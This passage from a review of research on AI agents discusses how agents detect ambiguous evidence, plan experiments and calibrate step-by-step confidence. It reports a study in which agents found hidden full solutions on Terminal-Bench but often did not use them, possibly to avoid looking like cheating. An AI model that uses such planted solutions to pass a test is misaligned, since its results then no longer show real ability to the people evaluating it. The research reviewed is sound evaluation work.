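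An "unresolved" outcome is useful because the agent doesn't have to choose one rule when the evidence fits several. But the label doesn't show whether the results were noisy, no available action could separate the rule from its rivals, or the agent chose poor tests. WorldAbduct also needs a fresh environment for its experiments. An agent can't rerun a real outage from the beginning, though it could practise on a simulated one.

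*Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its hypotheses as programs, checks them against everything it has seen, and uses them to plan experiments. It solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a test of discovering hidden rules. Programs make ambiguity easy to detect, because the agent can run two programs that fit the same history on a proposed action and see whether their predictions differ. Solving the games doesn't show that the agent detected when its evidence was insufficient, since it could have guessed a rule that happened to work.

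*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) already contains a suitable check. Its agent chooses experiments and updates its model of a system, and after each experiment the environment scores the agent's predictions on held-out cases. If the agent also forecast how much each experiment would improve that score, a tester could compare the forecasts with the actual improvements to measure how well calibrated the agent's estimates of information gain are.

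Agents also have to use what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect and fail to reconsider their plans when they find something else. Some agents may instead have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating. If the first explanation is right, an agent could open the log in case A and still overlook the line that names the disk.

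### Labels for each step

Matsnev has agents report two scores at every step, one for the request and one for the next action, which is the closest existing approach to labeling the source of uncertainty at each step. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, suggests labeling each step's confidence by the type of action, such as retrieving information, computing or running code. These labels could show that an agent's confidence tends to fall when it searches, but not whether the search engine was unreliable, the question was ambiguous or the fact was missing.

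One part of the proposal does respond to a possible cause. Before each tool call, the method estimates how likely the model thinks it is that the call will succeed, partly succeed, fail or return nothing. The confidence at step t is then

cₜ = δ × (raw confidence at step t) + (1 − δ) × cₜ₋₁ × γ

Here δ is a fixed weight, and γ equals the probability that the model had given to what happened. Suppose δ is 0.5, the previous confidence was 80% and the raw confidence is now 90%. If the tool succeeded, which the model had thought 90% likely, the new confidence is 81%. If it returned an error that the model had thought 5% likely, the new confidence is 47%.

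This would help flag a broken tool, but it would not separate cases A and B of the outage. The call counts as successful whether the log identifies the disk or contains traces that fit either fault, so γ would be the same in both cases.

Mao has tested the underlying confidence method on reasoning problems without tools, where its calibration error was 3.6% and 5.1% on two benchmarks, but has not yet tested the full system on agents. Mao plans to compare failure predictions made with and without the action labels, using the same confidence scores, to see whether the labels improve the predictions.
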